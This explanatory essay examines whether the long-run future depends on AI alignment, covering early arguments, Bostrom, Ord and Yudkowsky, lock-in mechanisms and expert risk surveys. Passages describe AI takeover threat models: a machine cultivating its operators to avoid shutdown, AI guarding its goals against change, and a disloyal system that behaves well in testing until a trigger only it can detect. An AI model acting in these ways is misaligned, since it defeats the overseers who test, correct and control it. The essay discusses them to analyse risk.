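# Does the long-run future depend on aligning AI?

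## What does it mean to say that the long-run future depends on aligned AI?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned if its behaviour and aims fit what the relevant people intend or value. Since the 1950s, some mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have claimed that the long-run future of humanity depends on alignment. They expect machines to surpass people one day at nearly all intellectual work, and they think those machines' behaviour could determine how things go for everyone who lives afterwards. They disagree, sometimes widely, about how likely a disaster is. Critics doubt that machines will ever get so much power, that the results would last, or that alignment would decide the outcome even if both were true.

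### The basic terms

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to shorten its waiting list. An aligned system would look for unused operating slots, while a misaligned one might delete names from the list. The definition of alignment has to leave open whose intentions should count, because people disagree about this, and managers, patients and taxpayers may want different things from the same hospital. The disagreement is at least as great when a system affects everyone alive.

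Robust alignment is alignment that holds in unfamiliar situations, under pressure, over time and as capability grows. The hospital's system is robustly aligned if it keeps the names on the list during an epidemic that nobody planned for, when it can't meet its target honestly, and after an upgrade that would let it falsify records unnoticed. A week of good test results is rather weak evidence that it would do so in all of these conditions.

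Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, so a single system could stand in for an accountant, a patent lawyer and a biochemist. People disagree so much about what the term means that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoid it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (noted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

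Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A single superintelligent system would reason better than the best physicists and negotiate better than the best diplomats. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom excludes Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, because it was clever in only one narrow domain. He also excludes the scientific community, which can do things no individual can, because it lacks the unity of a single intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it.

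An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) lists three kinds that don't involve early extinction: humanity never reaches advanced technology, reaches it in a form that is dismally and irremediably flawed, or reaches it in good shape and then permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example of a catastrophe without extinction is a worldwide tyranny that never ends. The Black Death was not an existential catastrophe. It killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, but civilisation did not collapse, as the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out on the Future of Life Institute's podcast about his book *The Precipice* (2020).

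The word "permanent" makes the definition hard to apply. If a dictatorship used AI to take over the world, people living under it couldn't be sure that this was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might still fall. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, therefore leans towards a definition based on expected value, under which an event qualifies if it reduces the expected value of the future by about as much as early extinction would, given what people can reasonably foresee. She adds that calling early extinction enormously bad is itself an ethical position, which someone who gives strong priority to preventing suffering may not share.

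### Where the claim comes from

The timeline of early arguments about AI risk in lukeprog's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) begins in 1863 with Samuel Butler, who feared that machines would replace people as the dominant agents on the planet. In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good was the first to tie the outcome to the machines' aims, in 1959. He reasoned that once a machine was good enough at design, people could have it design a better one, and machines would take over science and technology. He thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

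Good (1966) states the idea briefly in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which other writers usually date to 1965. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines. Good argues that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

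Much of the later literature is about that condition. Good returned to it in 1970, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces, to explain why being ready to cut the power would not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and favour older men who did not fear losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

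In 2003, Bostrom argued that "our entire future may hinge" on how people set the starting conditions for the first superintelligence. Its superior planning and the technologies it could invent might leave it without a rival, in which case it could bring about almost any outcome and block any interference. Its builders would choose its top-level goal, and it would tend to keep that goal, because an agent that wants X has a reason not to become one that wants Y if it sees that the change would make X less likely. Bostrom described several ways to get the starting conditions wrong. The builders might make a system that serves only themselves. They might mistakenly make one that turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Or they might create a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable today but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

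Ten years later Bostrom listed machine intelligence among other possible sources of existential risk, such as advanced biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology, and estimated how much was at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10^16 human lives of normal length, not counting space travel or digital minds. From this he drew a rule of thumb he named Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The publisher's description of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) illustrates the point about power with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Our fate could come to depend on machines in the same way, except that we get to make the first move. In an article from the Oxford Martin School, Bostrom predicted that the result would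 be either very good or catastrophically bad, with little in between, and warned that "we may only ever get one shot at this".

Ord told the Future of Life Institute that natural risks must be lower than about 1 in 1,000 per century, because otherwise humanity would be unlikely to have lasted 2,000 centuries. He thinks that since the arrival of nuclear weapons the danger has come mainly from human power, which has grown much faster than human wisdom, and he expects that what people do in these few centuries will define the whole future. In his book he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at one in six, with unaligned AI contributing about ten percentage points. *Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that he considers unaligned AI the highest existential risk. The figures are Ord's considered judgement, not measurements.

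Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident. They write that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding. They argue that engineers grow these systems by adjusting billions of numbers and cannot tell from those numbers what a system will do. Training for good behaviour might therefore instil strange goals that show only in new surroundings, much as evolution favoured survival and reproduction but produced creatures that crave ice cream. Kraus finds the case vivid but unproven. Nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what the world will have done by the time such a system exists.

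The basic idea has changed little since 1959, but its defenders put the odds of disaster anywhere from about one in ten to near certainty.

### The argument in five premises

Assembled from these writers, the argument runs:

1. AI systems will come to hold decisive influence over the world, or will be able to take it.
2. What happens then can last for an extremely long time.
3. The value of what lasts turns mainly on whether those systems robustly act in humanity's interest.
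4. Failure at that stage allows few further attempts, or none.
5. Success is neither assured nor out of reach.

The premise about influence covers a machine revolt, but also the possibility that people might hand over control voluntarily. lukeprog quotes a 1966 argument by a writer named Cade that a nation with a machine of superhuman judgement will want its help with major decisions. Restricting what the machine knows makes its advice worse, but lifting the restrictions in effect surrenders the government to it. Nations that refuse to give up control in this way risk domination by those that do. The argument doesn't require the machine to be hostile or especially ambitious.

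Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies could guard their models against theft, biological laboratories could tighten security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more capable system writes. An AI trying to seize power might also face billions of people and many other competent AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity would not know how to keep those agents on its side either. That reply depends on their view of how hard alignment is, so the dispute over power is not really separate from the dispute over alignment's difficulty.

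The premise no longer rests on speculation alone, as it did in Good's day. The research group METR estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. By May 2026, METR's chart showed at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people solve in full, the ARC Prize Foundation recorded a best AI score of about 0.5 per cent at the release in March 2026, and 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September on its standard set-up. Still, completing long tasks and solving puzzles is far short of running the world, and many forecasters expect progress to be slow. The Forecasting Research Institute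 (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported a median forecast for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong track records. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the experts gave an 80 per cent chance, and use a demanding definition of AGI: better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, rejects extrapolating from such progress altogether. Alliancy (2026), in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, quotes him calling large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, "not a viable path" to human intelligence.

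Extinction is permanent. For any other outcome, the premise about duration needs a mechanism. The usual candidate is lock-in, a state in which some feature of the world, such as its ruling values, very probably persists for an extremely long time. Lock-in could come about if an AI system protects its own goals from change, as Bostrom describes, but he notes that his argument applies only to a system with a definite, clearly identified top goal. Humans mostly have a jumble of competing drives instead, and an AI system might too.

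The argument depends most on the premise about value, and especially on the word "mainly" in it. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence could eliminate disease, poverty and perhaps ageing, but also that it could leave nothing of human worth. This wide range of outcomes does not show that the result depends mainly on alignment. It might depend mainly on who owns the systems, or on whether rival states go to war over them.

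On the view that there would be no further attempts, safety at some point depends for the first time on how an AI chooses to act, and nobody can undo a wrong choice. Kraus asks why there should be a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems strong enough to do irreversible harm. If capability grows without a jump, each generation of AI could help make the next one safe, and people would learn from mistakes they survive.

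The last premise is what makes the argument a reason to act. The future also depends on the Sun, but that gives nobody a reason to act, because the Sun will keep shining for billions of years whatever people decide. If competent AI systems were automatically aligned, nobody would need to work on alignment either. If alignment were impossible, the sensible course would be never to build the systems. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this position for present methods, and they propose an international halt.

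The conclusion requires the first four premises all to be true, so it can be less likely than it seems even if each premise is plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. The probability that all four are true is then about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A sceptic can fairly say that this is less than even. A defender can answer that a 41 per cent chance of the whole future depending on one technical property is far too high to ignore. Both are right about the arithmetic, so the remaining dispute is about the basis for the 80 per cent estimates.

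### Three readings of "depends"

People who accept all five premises can still mean different things by the conclusion. Aligned AI might be *necessary* for a good future, meaning that the future can't be good without it. It might be *sufficient*, meaning that a good future is secure once we have it. Or it might be the *largest single factor*, meaning only that nothing else makes as much difference. People easily switch between these readings, but an objection to one may not apply to the others.

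If alignment were necessary but easy, practically every developer would achieve it, but who gives the systems orders would still vary. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish misalignment from misuse, in which a person uses a system to do harm even though it may work exactly as designed, and from systemic risks, such as the concentration of power, which can arise without any single system behaving badly. These other dangers would then determine how the future turns out. The future would still depend on alignment, but only as a house fire depends on oxygen, which is necessary but doesn't explain why one house burns and another doesn't.

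Alignment could also be sufficient without being necessary. Imagine that robustly aligned AI would steer humanity past every other danger, but that humanity has further routes to a good future. It might never build superintelligence, and flourish under sound institutions. Or unaligned AI might produce something valuable. Greaves describes a takeover by AI that has no feelings at all, together with human extinction, after which the AI creates large numbers of other beings with high welfare. On her account this need not count as an existential catastrophe. (Good thought in 1970 that a world of unconscious machines would be worth exactly zero, but he was picturing one with nobody else in it.)

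On the largest-factor reading, alignment need not be either necessary or sufficient for a good future. Robust alignment might raise the chance of a good future a great deal, and more than anything else does, even if some aligned worlds still go wrong and some unaligned ones turn out all right. The table gives invented numbers for one world of each kind.

| Reading that holds | Chance of a good future with robustly aligned AI | Chance without it | Largest difference that any other factor makes |
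|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary only | 50% | 0% | 99 points |
| Sufficient only | 100% | 90% | 45 points |
| Largest factor only | 70% | 20% | 30 points |

The "necessary only" row assumes that a good future requires both aligned AI and shared control over it, that 99 per cent of such worlds get alignment right, and that control is as likely to be shared as not. Shared control then raises the chance of a good future from 0 to 99 per cent, while alignment raises it from 0 to 50 per cent. In the "sufficient only" row, robustly aligned AI guarantees a good future, but only one world in ten has it. Four worlds in five have sound institutions. Without robustly aligned AI, sound institutions still guarantee a good future, and unsound ones leave an even chance. Alignment again has the smaller influence, raising the chance of a good future by 10 percentage points, compared with 45 for sound institutions.

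The five premises use the word "mainly", so they support only the largest-factor reading. That reading is easier to defend than the slogan, but it requires comparing alignment with everything else that might shape the future, which is difficult. Yudkowsky and Soares assert something closer to necessity, if somebody builds a superintelligence. Sufficiency is the hardest of the three to pin down because it depends on the definition of alignment. If an aligned system is one that does what its developers want, Bostrom's superintelligence that serves only its makers is a counterexample. If it is one that acts in the interest of all humanity, sufficiency seems much more plausible, but somebody has to define that interest and get developers to build for it, which is in good part political work.

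## Could AI make an outcome permanent?

Every attempt to fix a society's course permanently either has failed or is too recent to judge. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. Anyone who claims that AI could make an outcome permanent has to explain what ended the earlier attempts and why the same causes wouldn't end one that used AI. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the fullest answer.

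### Why past regimes did not last

Outsiders ended many past regimes. Germany lost a world war, and the Spanish and their native allies conquered the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading it. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders. None has existed, but that is weak evidence about the future because none was technically feasible until recently.

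Rulers also die, and their successors want different things. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. AI systems would not age, and copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins, but if Sandberg is right, this removes a fairly small part of the obstacle to permanent rule. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, puts more weight on the turnover of whole populations, which could stop if people became immortal or lived as digital minds.

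Many revolts succeed because soldiers and police join them or stand aside. If loyal AI systems did the work of the army, the police and the civil service, a regime would no longer depend on people who might defect. Rebels would have to overpower it, which would be hopeless if it were strong enough.

New technology has changed values as well as governments. Farming brought people closer together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when no major technologies are left to invent. It could end earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a rival overtake it.

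Karnofsky also thinks governments might want to keep things as they are once there is less left to improve. Most of today's governments don't want that, because they answer to voters who expect improvement.

### How an institution could keep its values

Finnveden and colleagues assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but not that it is superintelligent. They also assume that some well-resourced people want stability and are willing to pay for it. They then have to show that these people could preserve a detailed statement of their values, get AI systems to act on it faithfully, and stop anything else from interfering.

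The easiest part of making an institution's values permanent is preserving a statement of them. A written constitution leaves many cases open, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined. An institution with AGI could instead store a mind to consult about new cases, perhaps an emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed difficult cases at length with the founders. The stored values might include a ban on certain weapons, a rule that all major decisions be democratic, or reverence for a particular religion.

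Digital storage makes copying errors extremely rare because errors in one copy can be corrected from the others. Suppose each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others, and a machine resets all the copies to the majority value once a year. With three copies, the majority will be wrong in about 3 of every 10,000 resets. With eleven, it will be wrong in about one in two billion. With 37, an archive of a million billion bits would have roughly a 1 in 7,000 chance of losing even one bit in a billion years. Real error-correcting codes need much less duplication. Computation can be protected in a similar way, by running each part of a calculation on several machines and passing on the most common answer. For a calculation of *w* operations, the corrected version needs a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*, which is manageable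 even when *w* is huge.

This depends on errors being independent. A meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy in it at once, so the institution would have to store copies around the world. Then only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

Faithful execution is harder, because an AI system that acts in the world also has to learn, and learning could change what it wants. If its values are as jumbled as human ones, perfect storage won't prevent drift. Finnveden and colleagues propose several remedies:

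- For important decisions, start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needs to know.
- Brief several copies differently and let them argue. If their verdicts depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, something has gone wrong.
- Return working systems to a tested state as often as the job allows, and have less experienced copies supervise the ones that must keep learning.
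- Take a majority vote among similar systems, which removes random drift.

A vote among copies of an AI system doesn't protect against an argument that sways every copy in the same direction. An institution worried about this could keep its systems from encountering such arguments, and in the extreme case it could stop philosophy or all technological progress. Values that people would reject on reflection could then persist because nobody is free to reflect on them.

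Testing can also miss disloyalty. A disloyal system might wait for a signal that its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, and misbehave only then. The suggested answer is to supervise systems closely in unprecedented situations and to read their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI transparent enough for this, but they admit they can't identify and exclude every source of drift.

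The argument that nothing outside the institution would interfere assumes that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight for years, but an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power in the meantime. Human or AI opponents would need to build weapons of mass destruction, assemble a rival power, or escape into space, and the institution could watch for all of these. In 2022, renting eight chips that together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person round the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, far too much to spend on everybody. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, and AGI might make the world much richer.

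Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so while stagnating completely. Complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes. To last longer, an institution would have to travel into space, where it might eventually meet equally powerful aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

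These are probabilities that such a society is possible, not that anyone will create it. Finnveden and colleagues say they aren't claiming that the future depends heavily on today's choices. It might not, if almost nobody would set up an institution whose goals they couldn't later change, or if most people would agree about what is good after thinking for long enough. They also don't claim that stability would take great effort. If people stopped dying, invention stopped, and anyone could easily align AI with any goal, the world's values might stabilize on their own.

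### Extinction, lock-in and weaker kinds of persistence

Even human extinction might not leave our part of the cosmos empty forever, the philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle the region. If both chances were 50 per cent, it would stay empty in one case in four. Humans would still be gone for good, but how much was lost would depend on how their replacements compared with us. The same applies to an AI takeover, which would probably leave an AI civilisation behind.

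Lock-in of values is different, because civilisation continues but its possible directions narrow. Finnveden and colleagues say that values are locked in worldwide if powerful actors could have ended up with many different values before a certain time, but afterwards hold only a much smaller range and are very unlikely to leave it. This definition includes cases where the people in charge could change course but almost certainly won't.

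MacAskill thinks that what he calls persistent path-dependence, which is weaker than lock-in, is enough to matter. An effect qualifies if history could easily have gone otherwise, if the effect is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it predictably changes the expected value of the future. Suppose that either the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after superintelligence arrives. Its system of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, so no constitution would have been locked in, but the future might still be better or worse because of which country became dominant.

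He also argues that rulers can make their power permanent in stages. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of falling shrinks fast enough from each period to the next, even though the periods get longer. For illustration, if a regime has a 20 per cent chance of falling in its first ten years, 10 per cent in the next twenty, 5 per cent in the next forty, and so on, the chance that it never falls is about 65 per cent. If the risk instead stays at 20 per cent in each period, only about one regime in a hundred survives twenty periods, or roughly ten million years.

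MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, name four events that could lock something in:

- **A handover of control from humanity to AI.** This could be voluntary or involuntary.
- **A permanent world government or global governing institution.** It would lack the outside rivals that have forced governments to change in the past.
- **Decisions about the treatment and legal rights of digital beings.** Their designers could choose what they want, so most of the population might come to consist of beings made to approve of the existing rules.
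- **The allocation of resources in space.** If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the first owners could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill reckons that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

Only an involuntary handover is clearly a failure of alignment. The rest could happen, and go badly, even if AI systems did exactly as they were told. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. This is one person's judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. If it is roughly right, much of what becomes permanent this century won't depend on whether AI is aligned.

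### Whose aims would last?

Humans can deliberately use AI to lock in an outcome only if the AI systems do what they want, so alignment has to come first. A dictator who handed his army to misaligned AI would not secure his own rule. If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up in charge than humans are to continue as usual without stable institutions. Progress on alignment therefore reduces the danger of a permanent AI takeover, but it also gives tyrants, churches and democracies a tool for making their own rule permanent.

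Finnveden and colleagues believe that people who want to lock in an outcome need to solve only a fairly easy version of the alignment problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and the methods could be slow and expensive because a dominant institution could ban any competing AI. But this helps only an institution that is already dominant. A government that is still racing its rivals can't spend decades studying each system before using it. The easy version is therefore available mainly if the great powers agree to share an institution, or if one of them gets far ahead by some other means. Finnveden and colleagues assume the first when they claim stability for millions of years.

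They don't discuss whether misaligned AI could build a stable order after a takeover. It would have most of the same tools, since it could copy itself, correct errors and do without human supporters. It would also have its own alignment problem, because its successors and helpers would have to share its aims. If those aims were a jumble of learned habits, they might drift for a very long time. Even so, people could remain permanently disempowered, as long as the aims never came to include giving power back.

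AI could also be slightly misaligned even though its makers believe it is aligned. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that founders might knowingly accept an imperfect handover to AI, because a single one could be better than endless imperfect handovers from one generation to the next. Error correction would then preserve the misalignment along with everything else.

### Doubts about permanence

Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. He later called lock-in one of the two weakest points in the series, describing his own treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noting that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail about how a dominant power could stay stable, but it says much less about how likely such a power is to arise.

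The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people move too quickly from immortality to stability. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, points out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". He thinks that only one kind of scenario comes close to producing lock-in, in which a single AI very quickly outgrows everyone else combined, and he doubts that this will happen. Even then, he expects the winner to meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. (A billion years would be long enough for most purposes, so this limits the word "forever" more than it limits the importance of lock-in.)

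Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* extends the point to large unified systems. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, its parts become more entangled, until changing it takes more work than starting again. Legal codes get more complex in the same way, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. He leaves open whether a world government would rot like a firm or renew itself like an industry with many competitors, and he accepts that such a government might also produce a totalitarian regime that nobody could dislodge.

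How strongly these examples count against lock-in depends on why the systems rot. Software decays largely because people keep changing it to suit a changing world. An institution that froze its AI systems and the world around them would avoid that, and Finnveden and colleagues say explicitly that stagnation is an option. Nations change their values partly because they consist of people with their own purposes, which aligned AI systems would not have. Hanson's examples are better evidence against a growing, inventive civilisation keeping its values fixed than against a stagnant one doing so. He also doubts that an AI's values will be stored in a separate module that learning doesn't change, and nobody has shown that they will be.

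Values may also drift before anything can lock them in. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik (2020) finds it unclear whether an advanced civilisation would preserve its goals, and thinks that any goals it did preserve might be far from those of people today. Medieval peasants would be horrified by much of modern life. If values are locked in only after many such changes, an outcome could become permanent without this generation having much say in it. MacAskill expects the opposite because he thinks AGI would compress much technological change into years or decades.

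Competition between powers is the hardest problem for the argument. Karnofsky considers it the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, since a government with total control at home can still be attacked from abroad. He suggests three ways it might end. The first developer of AI that automates research might turn a lead of months into the equivalent of centuries. The major powers might divide up the galaxy by an enforceable agreement. Or settlements in space might be so easy to defend that nobody attacks them. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives a similar list: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defenders. Without one of these, he finds it hard to see how humanity avoids what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition leads to an outcome almost no one would have chosen, as it did with the rise of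 agriculture.

Such a future might still be predictable. Karnofsky imagines a galaxy full of beings that do little except strive for resources, because the less driven ones lost out. No ruler would have locked in this outcome, and competition would erode the values people had given their AI systems. So even if Hanson is right to doubt a takeover, later generations might not be free to choose their future.

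Someone could accept all the mechanisms and still question whether anyone can tell in advance which permanent outcomes would be better. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* grants that MacAskill makes a robust case for path-dependence and persistence, but objects that he gives no evidence of a predictable effect on expected value. Narrowing the range of futures need not raise or lower the average. MacAskill does answer this objection for dictatorship, arguing that people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to hear an opposing view. It's much less obvious which allocation of star systems to aim for.

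### If lock-in is possible but avoidable

Karnofsky thinks most of his case holds even if nothing gets locked in. If advanced AI leads to a world that humans no longer run, this century could still be the last chance to shape that transition, even if billions of unpredictable years follow. But the stakes are smaller without lock-in, because later events could undo a mistake or a success.

If lock-in is possible, a society that avoids it this year faces the same choice next year, and once it locks in, it may never get to choose again. Finnveden and colleagues observe that any fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state makes entry almost certain in the end. For example, if the chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of staying out for 10,000 years would be less than 1 in 20,000. The only way to avoid this is to make the yearly chance shrink over time, which requires lasting rules of some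 kind. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people must fix some institutions to stop other people from fixing much more.

Hanson thinks this solution is dangerous because a central power strong enough to limit competition and protect a long period of moral debate could also impose its own values. He suspects that many who favour such powers want today's values to win. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes, among other precautions, that new global institutions should expire unless people renew them. That would help only if the institutions obeyed their own rules, and one that controlled the army could refuse to disband.

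Forethought's *Against Maxipok* concludes that people can influence what gets locked in, when, and whether lock-in happens at all. How much influence they have depends on who holds power. Humans who control aligned AI can choose not to make their arrangements permanent, include a way to amend them, or be persuaded to drop a bad idea before acting on it. After a takeover by misaligned AI, humans no longer have these options, and the AI decides whether the outcome lasts. The easier it is to avoid lock-in by humans, the more the case for permanence depends on AI takeover.

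## How widely do the possible outcomes range, and do they fall into two groups?

Which outcome becomes permanent matters only if the possible outcomes differ in value. If almost every future in which people survived were about equally good, a small error in alignment or a clumsy world constitution would do little harm, however long it lasted. To judge whether the value of the future depends *mainly* on alignment, we therefore need to estimate how much the possible futures differ in value and whether many of them are of middling value.

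### From vast suffering to a near-best future

These cases run roughly from worst to best.

- Vast suffering: MacAskill and Assadi, in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, imagine a civilisation that uses all the resources of the solar system to support huge numbers of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. They call it Common-sense Infernotopia.
- Extinction: people die out and nothing of moral value replaces them.
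- Survival without power: a misaligned superintelligence takes over and creates a future of almost no value, but it keeps some humans alive, as humans have done with giant pandas.
- A mediocre lasting order: a dictator whom nobody can remove keeps his subjects safe and fed, and spends the rest of the galaxy's resources on temples to his god.
- Common-sense utopia: a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer.
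- A near-best future: humanity achieves at least 90 per cent of the value it could feasibly have achieved. What this looks like depends on ethics. For someone who thinks that only happiness counts and that more is always better, it might be billions of galaxies full of the most joyful minds that physics allows.

Ranking these outcomes is easier than saying how much better one is than another. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use gambles to measure the differences. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, defining "best feasible" as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Another future is worth 0.3 if getting it for certain is as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. They call a future mostly great if it is worth more than 0.5. Values can also be negative. A future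 is worth −1 if a coin toss between it and the best feasible future is as good as extinction.

The measure works only for moral views that can consistently compare any two gambles, and not all can. It also makes "mostly great" a demanding standard. Anyone who values common-sense utopia at less than 0.5 must prefer a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

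### What AI researchers expect

Many AI researchers take both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of this group still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good ones.

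The best-known question was how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience at that event, held at Harvard, gave a mean of 50.5 per cent to a slightly different version, probably in part because worried people were more likely to come. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that newspapers reported the median as a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the question also covered disempowerment, so a researcher who was sure that humans would survive but thought they might permanently lose power over their future should also have given a high number.

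AI Impacts collected its next set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It received 2,052 responses (10 per cent) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The mean probability given for extinction or severe disempowerment was 18.3 per cent, and the median was 10 per cent, twice the 2023 median. Across three versions of the question combined (1,489 answers), 51 per cent of the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

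Nine in ten of the people invited didn't reply, and the answers are judgements about an event with no precedent. They were also well over a year old when they were published. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. Some people who have worked at such companies are at least as worried as the respondents. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of interviews, quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as putting the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at ten per cent or more. But the organisers chose the interviewees largely through their own contacts, and people who work on safety are over-represented.

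These figures cover only the worst outcomes. A researcher who gives extinction or disempowerment a 10 per cent chance might expect a nearly perfect future otherwise, or a mostly disappointing one. Some of the other answers suggest that researchers also worry about middling outcomes. Portfolio reports that roughly 70 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about authoritarian control of populations and about growing inequality, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Those questions covered only the next thirty years, though, and researchers may not be as worried about the same problems over the next million.

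### Dichotomy and the arguments for it

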